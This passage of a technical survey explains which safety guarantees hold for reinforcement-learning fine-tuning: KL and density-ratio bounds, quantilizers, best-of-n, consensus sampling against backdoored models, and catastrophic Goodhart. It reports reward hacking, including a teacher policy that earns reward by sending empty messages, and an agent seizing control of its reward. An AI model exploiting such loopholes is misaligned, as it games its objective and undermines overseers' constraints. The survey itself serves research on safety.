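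*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) tested a simpler version called HL-Gauss. It spreads each target in a bell curve over about six neighbouring values and trains the network to match that curve using cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. On 60 Atari games, HL-Gauss outperformed both C51 and ordinary training with a squared-error loss.

Farebrother and colleagues attribute most of HL-Gauss's improvement to its cross-entropy loss, which handles noisy targets better, rather than to its bounded range. When they kept the bounded output but trained it on squared errors, it did no better than an unbounded network. When they added random noise to the rewards, HL-Gauss lost performance more slowly than training on squared errors did.

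### Bounded critics for language models

A fixed range suits language models trained on problems with checkable answers. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the true value at any point in a response is the probability that the model will answer correctly.

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) reports that an ordinary critic made predictions outside this range and that training became unstable. Squeezing the critic's output into the range with an arctangent curve made training stable. The test was deliberately hard, using a setting that lets more of the critic's errors into the policy update.

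A critic can stay in range and still be uninformative. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether critics can tell when a solution becomes more or less likely to succeed. They estimated the true probability of success at several points in each response by sampling many continuations, then checked whether the critic's estimate moved in the same direction between points. Both critics they tested did about as well as chance. An unbounded critic was right 50.5% of the time, and a critic bounded between 0 and 1 and trained with a classification loss was right 50.7% of the time.

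In one response, the model falsely wrote "The only solution is x=0", which lowered its probability of success by 0.992, but the critic raised its estimate by 0.036. Wang and colleagues propose a critic that adds up a running score over the tokens before mapping the total into the allowed range. This critic got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time, which is still low, but training with it raised the average score on reasoning benchmarks by 7.0 to 8.4 points over PPO on the two main models.

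Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found that critics give nearly the same estimate throughout a response even when the true value changes sharply. One cause is that every token in a response has the same target, its final reward R. The average squared error then splits into two parts:

average of (estimate − R)² = (average estimate − R)² + variance of the estimates

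Suppose a response fails, so R is 0, and the true probability of success was 0.9 early on and 0.1 after a mistake. A critic that predicts these probabilities has a mean squared error of 0.41 on the response, while one that predicts 0.5 throughout has an error of 0.25. Over unlimited samples the correct predictions would still have the lower average error, but on any single response the loss pushes the critic towards a constant prediction. Neighbouring tokens make this worse, because their contexts are almost identical and push the critic in nearly the same direction. Li and colleagues trained the critic on only three well-separated tokens per response, which reduced its error by 11% to 36%, depending on the point in the response.

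A poorly initialized critic can also misdirect the policy's training. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) examines failures in training on long reasoning problems, where responses suddenly became short and accuracy fell. It attributes them partly to the common practice of initializing the critic as a copy of a reward model. To prevent this, *VAPO* (2025) follows that paper in training the critic alone before the policy starts learning from it.

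### Value clipping in PPO

Some versions of PPO clip value estimates in a different way. They limit how far an estimate moves from its previous value during one update, and leave the estimate itself without a ceiling. The usual code computes

clipped estimate = old estimate + clip(new estimate − old estimate, −ε, ε)

and trains on whichever of the new and clipped estimates has the larger squared error.

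For example, suppose the old estimate is 10, the target is 50 and ε is 0.2. Once the new estimate passes 10.2, the clipped estimate has the larger error. That error no longer depends on the network, so the gradient is zero and this sample stops pushing the estimate up. But the next batch clips around the new estimate, so 500 batches could move it by 100. Value clipping therefore slows corrections as well as errors, and it doesn't limit how far the estimate can eventually move.

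*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes value clipping as a detail that many implementations omit. The evidence that it helps is mixed. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020) found that clipping the policy ratio was essential on the six maps it studied, but that adding value clipping helped on only some of them. The paper suggests that value clipping may be useful only when the critic's estimates are very noisy.

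### The smaller of two critics

Fujimoto and colleagues took a different approach in TD3, an actor-critic method for tasks such as controlling robots. TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in the target:

target = reward + γ × min(estimate 1, estimate 2)

If two critics are independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability, the lower of their estimates is too low by 0.5 on average. Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimation to overestimation because the policy avoids actions with low estimates, so those errors spread less. The minimum also tends to be lower where the critics disagree more, which steers the policy toward situations with more reliable estimates. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (2024) generalizes the minimum to the average of several critics minus β times their standard deviation. With two critics and β = 1, this equals the minimum.

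Unlike a cap, the minimum of two critics' estimates can change the order of the actions. Suppose a second critic rates A, B and C in the earlier example at 10, 70 and 95. The minimums are 10, 70 and 90, so the agent correctly chooses C. But if the second critic makes the same mistakes as the first, the minimums are 140, 120 and 90, and the agent still chooses A. Shared mistakes are likely because both critics learn from the same data and targets.

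In offline learning, the minimum of several critics' estimates can still be far too high. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) compared estimates with real returns on three datasets for a simulated hopping robot. The minimum of two critics was too high by 3.7 million to 26 trillion, depending on the dataset, and the minimum of 20 critics by 2,470 to 885,000.

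### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar and colleagues' own method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), lowers estimates where the data are thin. It is a penalty and not a clamp, yet it comes with a theorem about the policy's true return. In its simplest version, the critic minimizes its usual squared error plus α times its average estimate over a chosen mix of actions. For a single decision with no later steps, this lowers the estimate for each action by

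α × (action's share of the chosen mix) / (action's share of the data)

Suppose the mix gives A, B and C equal shares, α is 24, and the data contain mostly C:

| Action | Share of data | Original estimate | Reduction | CQL estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 140 | 160 | −20 | 20 |
| B | 15% | 120 | 53 | 67 | 80 |
| C | 80% | 90 | 10 | 80 | 90 |

The agent now chooses C. Every CQL estimate is also below the true value, so the agent can expect to earn at least 80 from C.

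The theorem says that, with high probability, the CQL estimate is at most the true value, minus a term that grows with α, plus a term for sampling error. A large enough α therefore makes the estimate a lower bound for every action in every recorded situation. A refined version also raises the estimates of actions in proportion to their share of the data. This makes it less pessimistic, and it bounds the policy's average value in each situation without bounding every action separately. The proofs make several assumptions:

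- Rewards have a known maximum size, and sampling errors shrink with the square root of the number of recorded examples. If A had made up 80% of the data in the table and still had an error of 120, its reduction would have been 10 and its CQL estimate 130, far above its true value of 20.
- The data contain every action in every recorded situation.
- The critic can store each estimate exactly, as a table can. Kumar and colleagues extend the result to linear models and some neural networks, but leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.
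- α is large enough. The required size depends on how noisy the rewards and the environment are, which developers rarely know.
- When the policy is learning at the same time, it changes slowly.

The bound held in the experiments, even though they used deep networks. On the three hopping-robot datasets, the refined version underestimated the real returns by 7 to 43 and the simple version by 23 to 157, so the refinement tightened the bound. A competing method that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions still overestimated the returns, by 4 to 1,399.

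CQL is one of a family of methods called pessimistic. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that subtracts a margin of error from each estimate, with a larger margin where there are fewer examples. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) outlines a proof that this penalty outweighs the estimation error, so the final estimate is a lower bound on the learned policy's true value. But the penalty also makes the agent avoid unfamiliar actions even when they are very good. If C had been the rare action in the table, its estimate would have fallen to −70.

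### What a lower bound adds to a cap

Capping value estimates at 100 stops them from growing without limit, but an estimate below the cap is compatible with any true return from −100 to 100. A valid lower bound of 80 guarantees something about behaviour, namely that the chosen policy will earn at least 80 on average. Rare disasters are still possible with that average, and the guarantee no longer holds if the policy reaches situations that the data do not cover.

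Like TRPO's theorem, CQL's guarantee concerns only the training reward. If the recorded data come from the racing agent that spins in circles, they contain many examples of spinning, so CQL hardly lowers its value estimate for spinning, and the lower bound on the score is high and correct. Finishing the race is rare in the data, so CQL lowers its estimate more for finishing.

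## What a bound on distance from a trusted model proves

The theorems behind TRPO and CQL cover only the training reward. A limit on how far a policy has moved from a trusted model also covers harms that nobody thought to put in the reward, because it constrains the probability of every possible set of outputs. How much it rules out depends on the distance measure. KL divergence, the usual choice, only weakly limits how much more likely a rare harm can become.

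### The event bound

Suppose the reference model writes working malware with probability q, and the trained policy does so with probability p. Sort all possible responses into two boxes, malware and everything else, and keep only the labels on the boxes. Sorting discards information, so the two models' labels can't be further apart than their full responses were. This is the data-processing inequality, and here it gives

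p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ KL(trained policy ‖ reference model)

The left side is the KL divergence between the two distributions over labels. *On the Relationship Between Information-Theoretic Privacy Metrics And Probabilistic Information Privacy* (2023) derives the same inequality for privacy, and *Strengthened Information-theoretic Bounds on the Generalization Error* (2019) uses it to bound the probability of an undesirable event in learning theory.

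If the trusted model writes malware with probability q of one in a million and the divergence is at most 1 nat, the policy's probability p of writing malware can be as high as 9.5%, or 95,000 times q. The natural logarithm of 95,000 is about 11.5, and multiplying it by p adds 1.09 nats to the divergence. All other responses become slightly less likely, which subtracts 0.09 nats. With a limit of 10 nats, p can reach 76%, and with a limit of 13.8 nats or more, the policy can write malware every time.

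This bound is the tightest possible given only q and the divergence, because some policy always reaches it. That policy multiplies the probability of every malware response by p/q and scales down the probabilities of all other responses by a common factor.

Making the harm rarer under the trusted model helps little. If q is one in a billion, a divergence of 1 nat still allows p to reach 5.9%. *Learning Communities in the Presence of Errors* (2015) proves a looser bound that shows why. It says p is at most the larger of 2D/ln(2/q) and e√(2q), where D is the divergence in nats. The first expression depends on q only through a logarithm, so lowering q from one in a million to one in a trillion reduces it by only about half.

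### Density-ratio caps

A density-ratio cap requires that the trained policy make no response more than M times as likely as the reference model does. Adding up the probabilities of all the malware responses then gives

p ≤ M × q

The same addition works for any cost that is never negative: the policy's expected cost is at most M times the reference model's.

Total variation, another common measure of distance, is the largest difference between the two models in the probability of any event, so a limit of t gives p ≤ q + t. The table compares the three. A ratio cap of M keeps the KL divergence at or below ln M, so a cap of 2.72 is stricter than the 1-nat limit, and a cap of 22,026 is stricter than the 10-nat limit.

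| Limit | Highest p when q is 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL of 1 nat | 22% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| Ratio of 2.72 | 0.27% | 0.00027% | 0.00000027% |
| KL of 10 nats | 100% | 76% | 52% |
| Ratio of 22,026 | 100% | 2.2% | 0.0022% |
| Total variation of 0.05 | 5.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Only a ratio cap, or a bound that implies one, keeps rare events rare in proportion. If a policy makes even one response more than M times as likely as the reference does, the event of producing exactly that response violates p ≤ M × q. KL divergence averages the logarithms of the ratios, so an enormous ratio on a small share of responses barely raises it.

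The cap has to cover whole responses, because the ratios for individual tokens multiply. A cap of 1.01 on each token allows a ratio of 1.01⁵⁰⁰, about 145, over a 500-token response. A cap of 2 on each token allows 2⁵⁰⁰, which is too large to be a useful limit.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed an agent, called a quantilizer, around a ratio cap. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the design. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction f (the top 10% for a 0.1-quantilizer), keeping their relative weights.

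Every action entirely within the top tenth becomes ten times as likely as before, an action that straddles the boundary gets the remaining probability, and all other actions get none. No action becomes more than 1/f times as likely, so the expected cost is at most 1/f times that under the trusted distribution. This holds for any non-negative cost, even one that nobody has written down.

Suppose the trusted distribution covers 1,000 equally likely plans, one of which does $1 million of damage. Picking a plan at random costs $1,000 on average. If the damaging plan happens to have the highest utility score, a maximizer always chooses it, while a 0.1-quantilizer chooses it one time in 100, for an average cost of $10,000. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the example of a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random pick is very likely safe even though nobody has inspected the apples.

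The quantilizer also gets the most utility possible under a cap of 1/f. No action may receive more than 1/f times its trusted probability, so the best strategy is to give the top-ranked action its full allowance, then the next, until the probabilities sum to one, which is what a quantilizer does. Quantilizing also answers Armstrong's objection that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximizer. MIRI points out that building a maximizer may be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. If the trusted distribution assigns very little probability to building a maximizer, a quantilizer will rarely build one.

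Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when the guarantee fails. He splits the true reward into the proxy reward and an unknown remainder. If the remainder is never positive, and averages at least −k over human demonstrations, then the quantilizer's true reward is at least its average proxy reward minus k/f. This guarantee can fail if the remainder is positive for some actions. Suppose half of the demonstrated actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100. The remainder averages zero, so the demonstrations look harmless, but a 0.5-quantilizer might select exactly the harmful half. If the remainder has a lower limit but no upper one, the best guarantee comes from either plain imitation or maximizing the proxy. If it has no limit in either direction, quantilizers have no guarantee, while imitation still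 has one.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxy rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, although the real aim was to stay up and move ahead. He trained networks to imitate the best-scoring fraction of human demonstrations, and compared them with agents trained to maximize the proxy. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizers on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, a 0.01-quantilizer did much better on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on a hill-climbing car and a pinball game. The theorem applied only to pinball, and even there only to an exact quantilizer. A network that imitates a sample of demonstrations only approximates one, so its ratios have no proven cap.

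Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee. A 0.1-quantilizer that makes ten decisions may produce a given sequence up to 10¹⁰ times as often as the trusted distribution would. An agent that chooses a thousand times between two actions, each equally likely under the trusted distribution, can follow any sequence with certainty if the cap on each choice is 2. The caps on single choices therefore don't rule out harms that depend on the whole sequence, as when the choices spell out a computer program. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* addresses this by quantilizing over whole policies, and gives an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the problem.

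A strict cap also reduces performance. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers limits on the strength of optimization, citing Taylor's paper as its example, and expects them to reduce performance too much to be worthwhile as a safety measure.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling automatically caps the ratio at n. The system draws n responses from the reference model, scores them with a reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. It can return only a response it has drawn, and the chance of drawing a given response at least once in n attempts is at most n times its probability under the reference model. The cap therefore holds however bad the reward model is.

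Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of each response when no two have the same reward. Let F be the probability that one draw scores no higher than response y, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns y with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ, since all n draws must score no higher than y and at least one must be y itself. They use this formula to prove that

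KL(best-of-n ‖ reference model) ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

The right side can be much larger than the actual divergence, though earlier papers treated the two as equal. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and the reward model prefers one, then as n grows, best-of-n soon returns that one almost every time. The divergence levels off at ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the right side keeps growing. The right side is accurate when each response is so unlikely that the n draws almost never include the same one twice, as is typical of long texts.

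The different distance measures make very different promises about this one policy. Take n = 100, and a harm with a probability of one in a million under the reference model:

- The ratio cap of 100 limits the harm to 0.01%.
- The KL divergence is at most 3.6 nats, which by itself would allow about 31%.
- The total variation can be as high as 0.945, according to a formula that Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives. By itself, this would allow 94.5%.

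A developer who reported only the divergence of this system would be throwing away nearly all of its protection.

Responses chosen under the cap can still be bad. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cases where the true reward rises with n and then falls. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case where the expected loss relative to the best policy grows at least in proportion to √n, at a rate set by the reward model's average error, before levelling off.

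One option is pessimistic selection, which marks down responses with uncertain scores before choosing among them. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves performance bounds for ordinary and pessimistic selection in a simple mathematical setting, and the bounds favour pessimistic selection. The ratio cap still holds, because any method that returns one of n draws from the reference model has a ratio of at most n, however it chooses among them.

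### The limit on average reward

Experiments had found that a policy's gain in reward grows roughly with the square root of its KL divergence from the reference model. Mroueh proves that this is a ceiling for any training method, as long as the reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference model:

|average reward after − average reward before| ≤ σ√(2 × KL)

Roughly, a sub-Gaussian reward has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. More exactly, the reward r satisfies log E[exp(λ(r − mean))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every real number λ, where E is the average under the reference model.

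The proof takes two steps. A standard inequality for KL divergence states that the new average of any function f is at most the divergence plus the logarithm of the old average of e^f. Setting f = λ(r − mean), with λ positive, gives

λ × gain ≤ KL + λ²σ²/2

Dividing by λ and setting λ = √(2 × KL)/σ, which minimizes the right side, gives the result. Replacing r by −r gives the same limit on a decrease in the expected value of r.

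With σ = 1, a policy can gain at most 1.41 at a KL divergence of 1 nat and 4.47 at 10 nats. This bound is fairly tight for best-of-n. *From Curiosity to Caution* shows that when true rewards follow a normal distribution, even a perfect selector gains only the average maximum of n normal draws. For 100 draws and σ = 1, that average is 2.51, and Mroueh's bound is 2.69.

Since the bound holds in both directions and for any reward, it would also limit how far the true reward can fall, but calculating that limit requires knowing σ for the true reward. As Mroueh notes, developers may know the tails of the proxy without knowing those of the true reward, and rare disasters make σ very large. For example, a harm that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model and a cost of $1 million costs $1 on average, with a standard deviation of $1,000, but the smallest σ that satisfies the condition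 is about $190,000. Mroueh's bound then lets the average cost rise by about $270,000 at 1 nat. The event bound allows an average cost of $95,000, and a ratio cap of 2.72 allows an average cost of $2.72.

If the reward always lies between 0 and 1, σ is at most 0.5. The limit then reaches 1 at a divergence of 2 nats, and beyond that it adds no restriction to the one the reward's range already sets. Somewhat heavier tails, which Mroueh calls sub-gamma, add a term proportional to the divergence. With still heavier tails, there may be no finite limit.

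### Near access-freeness

Copyright is a case in which developers can build the trusted model. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) calls a model k-near access-free on a prompt if, for every copyrighted work in its training data, its output distribution is within k bits of the distribution of a model trained without that work. In the strictest version, the model can be at most 2ᵏ times as likely as the trusted model to produce any given output, so a model within 10 bits reproduces the work at most 1,024 times as often as one that has never seen it. That is usually tolerable, because a model that has never seen a long text would reproduce it only by chance, with a probability that shrinks exponentially with the text's length.

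Vyas and colleagues also give a version for KL divergence, with the extra assumption that the logarithm of the ratio stays close to its average except with some probability δ. The probability of copying is then at most the safe model's probability times a factor slightly above 2ᵏ, plus δ. In the malware example at 1 nat, the logarithm is 11.5 for the 9.5% of responses that are malware and about −0.1 for the rest. The malware value is far from the average of 1, so δ would have to be at least 9.5%, the full probability of malware.

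Training a separate model without each work would take far too much compute. Vyas and colleagues instead split the data in two so that each work appears in only one half, and train a model on each half. For any work, one of the two models was trained without it. The combined model gives each output a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. This probability is at most 1/(1 − t) times the probability either model gives that output, where t is the total variation distance between the two models.

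Suppose the two models have each memorized a different work. Each recites its work half the time, and otherwise they behave identically. The smaller of the two models' probabilities for each work is zero, so the combined model never recites either one. Here t is 0.5, and the ratio cap is 2.

This combined distribution is hard to sample from for neural networks, so a more practical version draws from a model trained on all the data. It rejects any output that this model makes more than 2ᵏ times as likely as either half-data model does, and draws again. Rejection raises the probability of the accepted outputs, so if the method accepts a fraction ν of its draws, the final cap on the ratio is 2ᵏ/ν.

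The guarantee provides limited copyright protection. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a near access-free model can still enable verbatim copying. The definition covers one prompt at a time, so the total allowed divergence grows when a user sends many. It also covers only prompts that are independent of the training data. A prompt built from a work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, can lead even a safe model, trained without access to the work, toward its wording. The safe model's probability of producing that wording, which the bound relies on, is then no longer tiny. In the extreme case, a prompt contains the whole text and asks the model to print it, and the safe model also prints it. Vyas and colleagues consider this acceptable, just as people don't blame a word processor when a user pastes text into it.

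### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, extend this approach to a group of models of which some may be malicious. The operator has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random, draws an output from it, and asks all k models how probable that output is. It accepts the output with probability

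(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

The average in the denominator is also the probability of drawing the output, so the two cancel. The chance of returning a given output in any one round is therefore at most the average of the s smallest probabilities the models assign it. This can't exceed the average probability under the s safe models, because no s models can have a lower average than the s smallest. Over R rounds, the chance of a harmful output is at most R times the safe models' average. In effect, this is a ratio cap relative to the safe models' average, which holds even though nobody has identified the safe models, and no malicious model can push an output's probability above it.

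Malicious models can make the algorithm abstain more often. Suppose two of three models are safe and their output distributions overlap by at least 20%, where overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of the two safe models' probabilities. The algorithm then abstains with probability at most 0.9ᴿ after R rounds, or about 12% after 20 rounds. If the safe models' distributions don't overlap, the algorithm may abstain every time.

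Kalai and colleagues tested the method on images in which a malicious source had invisibly embedded a 20-digit card number. Picking one of three sources at random returns such an image a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling returned none, while its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. They present this as a sanity check. The test was easy because both honest sources were the same image model, so they agreed completely. The outputs of independently trained language models may overlap very little, and the overlap can shrink exponentially as the output gets longer. The method therefore suits short or tightly specified answers better than essays.

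A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), tracks the acceptance probability after failed rounds and uses it to identify models that are unsafe for a particular task.

### How often the reference model does harm

All of these guarantees depend on q, the reference model's own probability of harm on the given prompt. If the reference model gives dangerous instructions 10% of the time on some prompt, a ratio cap of 10 lets the trained policy give them every time. Adding more reference models helps only if they fail on different prompts. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to do better against a backdoor planted in one model than against jailbreaks, which often work on many models.

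Measuring a small q takes many samples. If a developer draws a million responses and finds no harm, q is below about three in a million with 95% confidence, and a best-of-100 response is then harmful at most about three times in 10,000. If the target is one harmful response in a billion, the same cap of 100 requires q to be at most one in 100 billion, and confirming that by plain sampling would take about 300 billion harmless responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to estimate such probabilities.

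*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses a cap on a policy's likelihood ratio to a safe initial policy to guarantee that risk stays within a chosen limit as the policy improves in stages. The proof is by induction. It shows that if the risk is within the limit at one stage, it is also within the limit at the next, but it assumes that the initial policy meets the limit.

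## Where a small divergence still permits bad outcomes

A policy can stay very close to its reference model in KL divergence and still behave badly. The event bound allows rare harms to become common. A few enormous reward errors can also dominate the average reward, the reference model may only imitate the people the developers trust, and small changes to each action can lead to very different situations.

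### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Mroueh's limit on the average reward requires light-tailed rewards. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens without this condition. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−ax) for every positive a. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that, given any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite average, for every target M and every positive ε there is another distribution with an average above M and a KL divergence from the original below ε.

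For example, suppose the reward under the reference model exceeds x with probability 1/x², for x of at least 1. Its average is 2. Rewards above 1,000 have a probability of one in a million, and they average 2,000. Raising their total probability to 1% adds about 20 to the average reward, and the divergence is only

0.01 ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats

The same gain requires less divergence when the rewards are more extreme. Rewards above a million have a probability of one in a trillion. Raising that probability to one in 100,000 also adds about 20 to the average reward, with a divergence of about 0.00015 nats.

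The general proof uses the same method. Raising the probability of a reward above t to c/t adds at least c to the average as t grows, and the divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/P(X > t)). For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero. For an exponential tail, where P(X > t) = e^−t, the logarithm equals t and the divergence stays near c. Adding 10 to the average then requires a divergence of at least 7.6 nats.

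Theorem 3 extends the result to language models, where each token is appended to the text so far and the reward depends only on the finished text. One can therefore multiply the probability of every high-reward response by one factor and that of every other response by another, then compute the next-token probabilities that produce this distribution. The resulting policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small divergence.

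If the true utility has light tails, such a tiny divergence can barely change its average, so almost all the gain in reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The name is a little strong, since the policy is still about as useful as the reference model. But the theorem applies equally to costs, so if the damage from the reference model's mistakes is heavy-tailed, some policy within any KL limit causes arbitrarily high average damage.

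Theorem 4 covers a favourable case, in which the proxy reward is the true utility plus an independent error, both have light tails, and utility has no upper limit. The average utility of the best policy then grows without limit as the KL coefficient β falls to zero. The best policy multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to e^(reward/β). This factor is the product of a utility term and an error term, and because the two are independent, the error does not interfere with selection for utility.

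Real errors are probably not independent of utility. Suppose only mediocre answers, with a true utility between −1 and 1, have any error in their scores. If that error varies more widely than utility does, nearly all of the highest scores belong to mediocre answers, even though the error averages zero at every level of utility. Kwa and colleagues think some dependence explains why too much optimization made language models worse in earlier experiments, although reward models seem to have light tails.

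"Catastrophic Goodhart" tests two open reward models for heavy tails, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores were roughly normal on 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, Pythia's scores were also roughly normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. A search for token sequences with very high scores found none that a policy could exploit with only a small divergence. Using the best one 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and other reward models may have heavier tails.

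### Bounding the reward or changing the divergence

A bounded reward cannot have a heavy tail, so capping each reward removes this problem, although a cap can hide real gains and losses. Kwa and colleagues point out that bounding only the average reward does not remove it. Suppose training maximizes a bounded function of the average reward, minus a KL penalty. Once the average is high, raising it further adds almost nothing to this objective, so the best way to improve the objective is to reduce the divergence. By Theorem 3, some policies have a very high average reward and almost no divergence, and these policies are no more useful than the reference model.

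Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α above 1:

D_α = ln(average of (π/π_ref)^(α−1) under π) / (α − 1)

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest density ratio, so a bound on it approaches a cap on that ratio. Higher orders give large ratios more weight. In the example above, raising the threshold from 1,000 to a million reduces the KL divergence from 0.08 to 0.00015 nats, but the Rényi divergence of order 2 stays at about 4.6 nats.

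Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the gain in reward finite for a class of heavy tails that shrink at least as fast as e^−(x/K)^θ, up to a constant, where θ can be below 1. The 1/x² tail is too heavy for this class, but Hölder's inequality still gives a finite bound on the gain for Rényi orders above 2. In their experiments, which included artificially heavy tails and attacks on the reward model, higher-order Rényi penalties restrained extreme rewards better than a KL penalty did, and kept the proxy reward closer to a more trusted one.

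### Reference models that imitate people

Developers usually trust certain people more than they trust the reference model, which is only trained to predict what people do. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can be close to a good imitator but very far from the people it imitates.

Suppose a person never deletes files and an imitator deletes them 0.5% of the time. The KL divergence of the person relative to the imitator is 0.005 nats, so the imitation looks very accurate. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence relative to the imitator but infinite divergence relative to the person. This is possible because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, which guarantees that two points near a third are near each other. A policy that deletes the files every time has a divergence of only ln 200, or 5.3 nats,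 relative to the imitator.

Predictive training makes such gaps likely because it penalizes a model heavily for ruling out things people do, but only lightly for leaving a little probability on things they never do.

Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns an ideal imitator that treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how the trusted people act. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2^−n, and programs that predict their actions well gain weight. The theorem states that when something happens for the first time, some policy can earn nearly the maximum reward from then on while staying close to the imitator. The required divergence depends on the number of bits needed to describe the event, the reward and the target level of reward, plus a constant.

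Any program that predicts the people well can be modified to switch to maximizing reward when the event happens. The original and modified programs make the same predictions until then, so earlier data cannot distinguish them. If the added instruction takes Δ bits, the modified programs together have at least 2^−Δ of the total weight when the event occurs. A policy that then maximizes reward has a divergence of at most Δ × ln 2 nats from the imitator. For 20 bits, this bound is about 14 nats.

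Capping the density ratio does not avoid the problem, because the policy makes no sequence of actions more than 2^Δ times as likely as the imitator does. More training data helps only by making simple events less likely to be new. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The result matters for safety if near-maximal reward is dangerous, for example because an agent can get it only by taking control of its reward. The result shows that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it. The ideal imitator cannot be computed, which Cohen and colleagues call the main limitation of their negative results.

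They also show that total variation distance is a worse choice than KL divergence. Their Theorem 2 states that under a limit on total variation, the best policy raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the reward. Moving 5% of probability uses the same amount of the limit wherever it goes, so the best policy moves it to the highest-scoring behaviour, even if the trusted person would never do it and the reference model is a perfect copy of that person. A finite KL divergence would at least rule out actions to which the reference model gives zero probability.

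### The silent teacher

To test part of this argument, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral-8x7B, a model trained only to predict text, played the student and was also the teacher's reference model. After each student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

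They first tried the usual penalty on each token, but the teacher either learned nothing or found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty hardly mattered. They therefore built a limit into the policy. At each token, the policy mixes a trained distribution with Mixtral's own, in proportions chosen to keep the total divergence over the conversation within 10 or 20 nats.

With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student usually replied with empty messages too, and each of these scored 0.5 for its neutral tone. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher sent empty messages only part of the time.

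Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. Once a transcript contains several empty replies, Mixtral itself predicts more of them, so staying silent adds little divergence. This resembles the policy in Theorem 1, whose divergence also comes from a single switch to a simple pattern. But silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment does not test the claim that reward-maximizing policies are simple.

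GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which it chose the first model named.

| | 20 nats or Mixtral | 10 nats or Mixtral | 20 nats or 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 11.3% | 15.3% | 17.7% |
| More complex or unpredictable | 4.0% | 29.0% | 14.3% |

If a policy stays within a 10-nat divergence limit and always shows some behaviour, that behaviour must have a probability of at least e^−10, or one in 22,026, under the reference model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence, so they infer that the trained teacher was further from real conversations than from Mixtral, the reference model.

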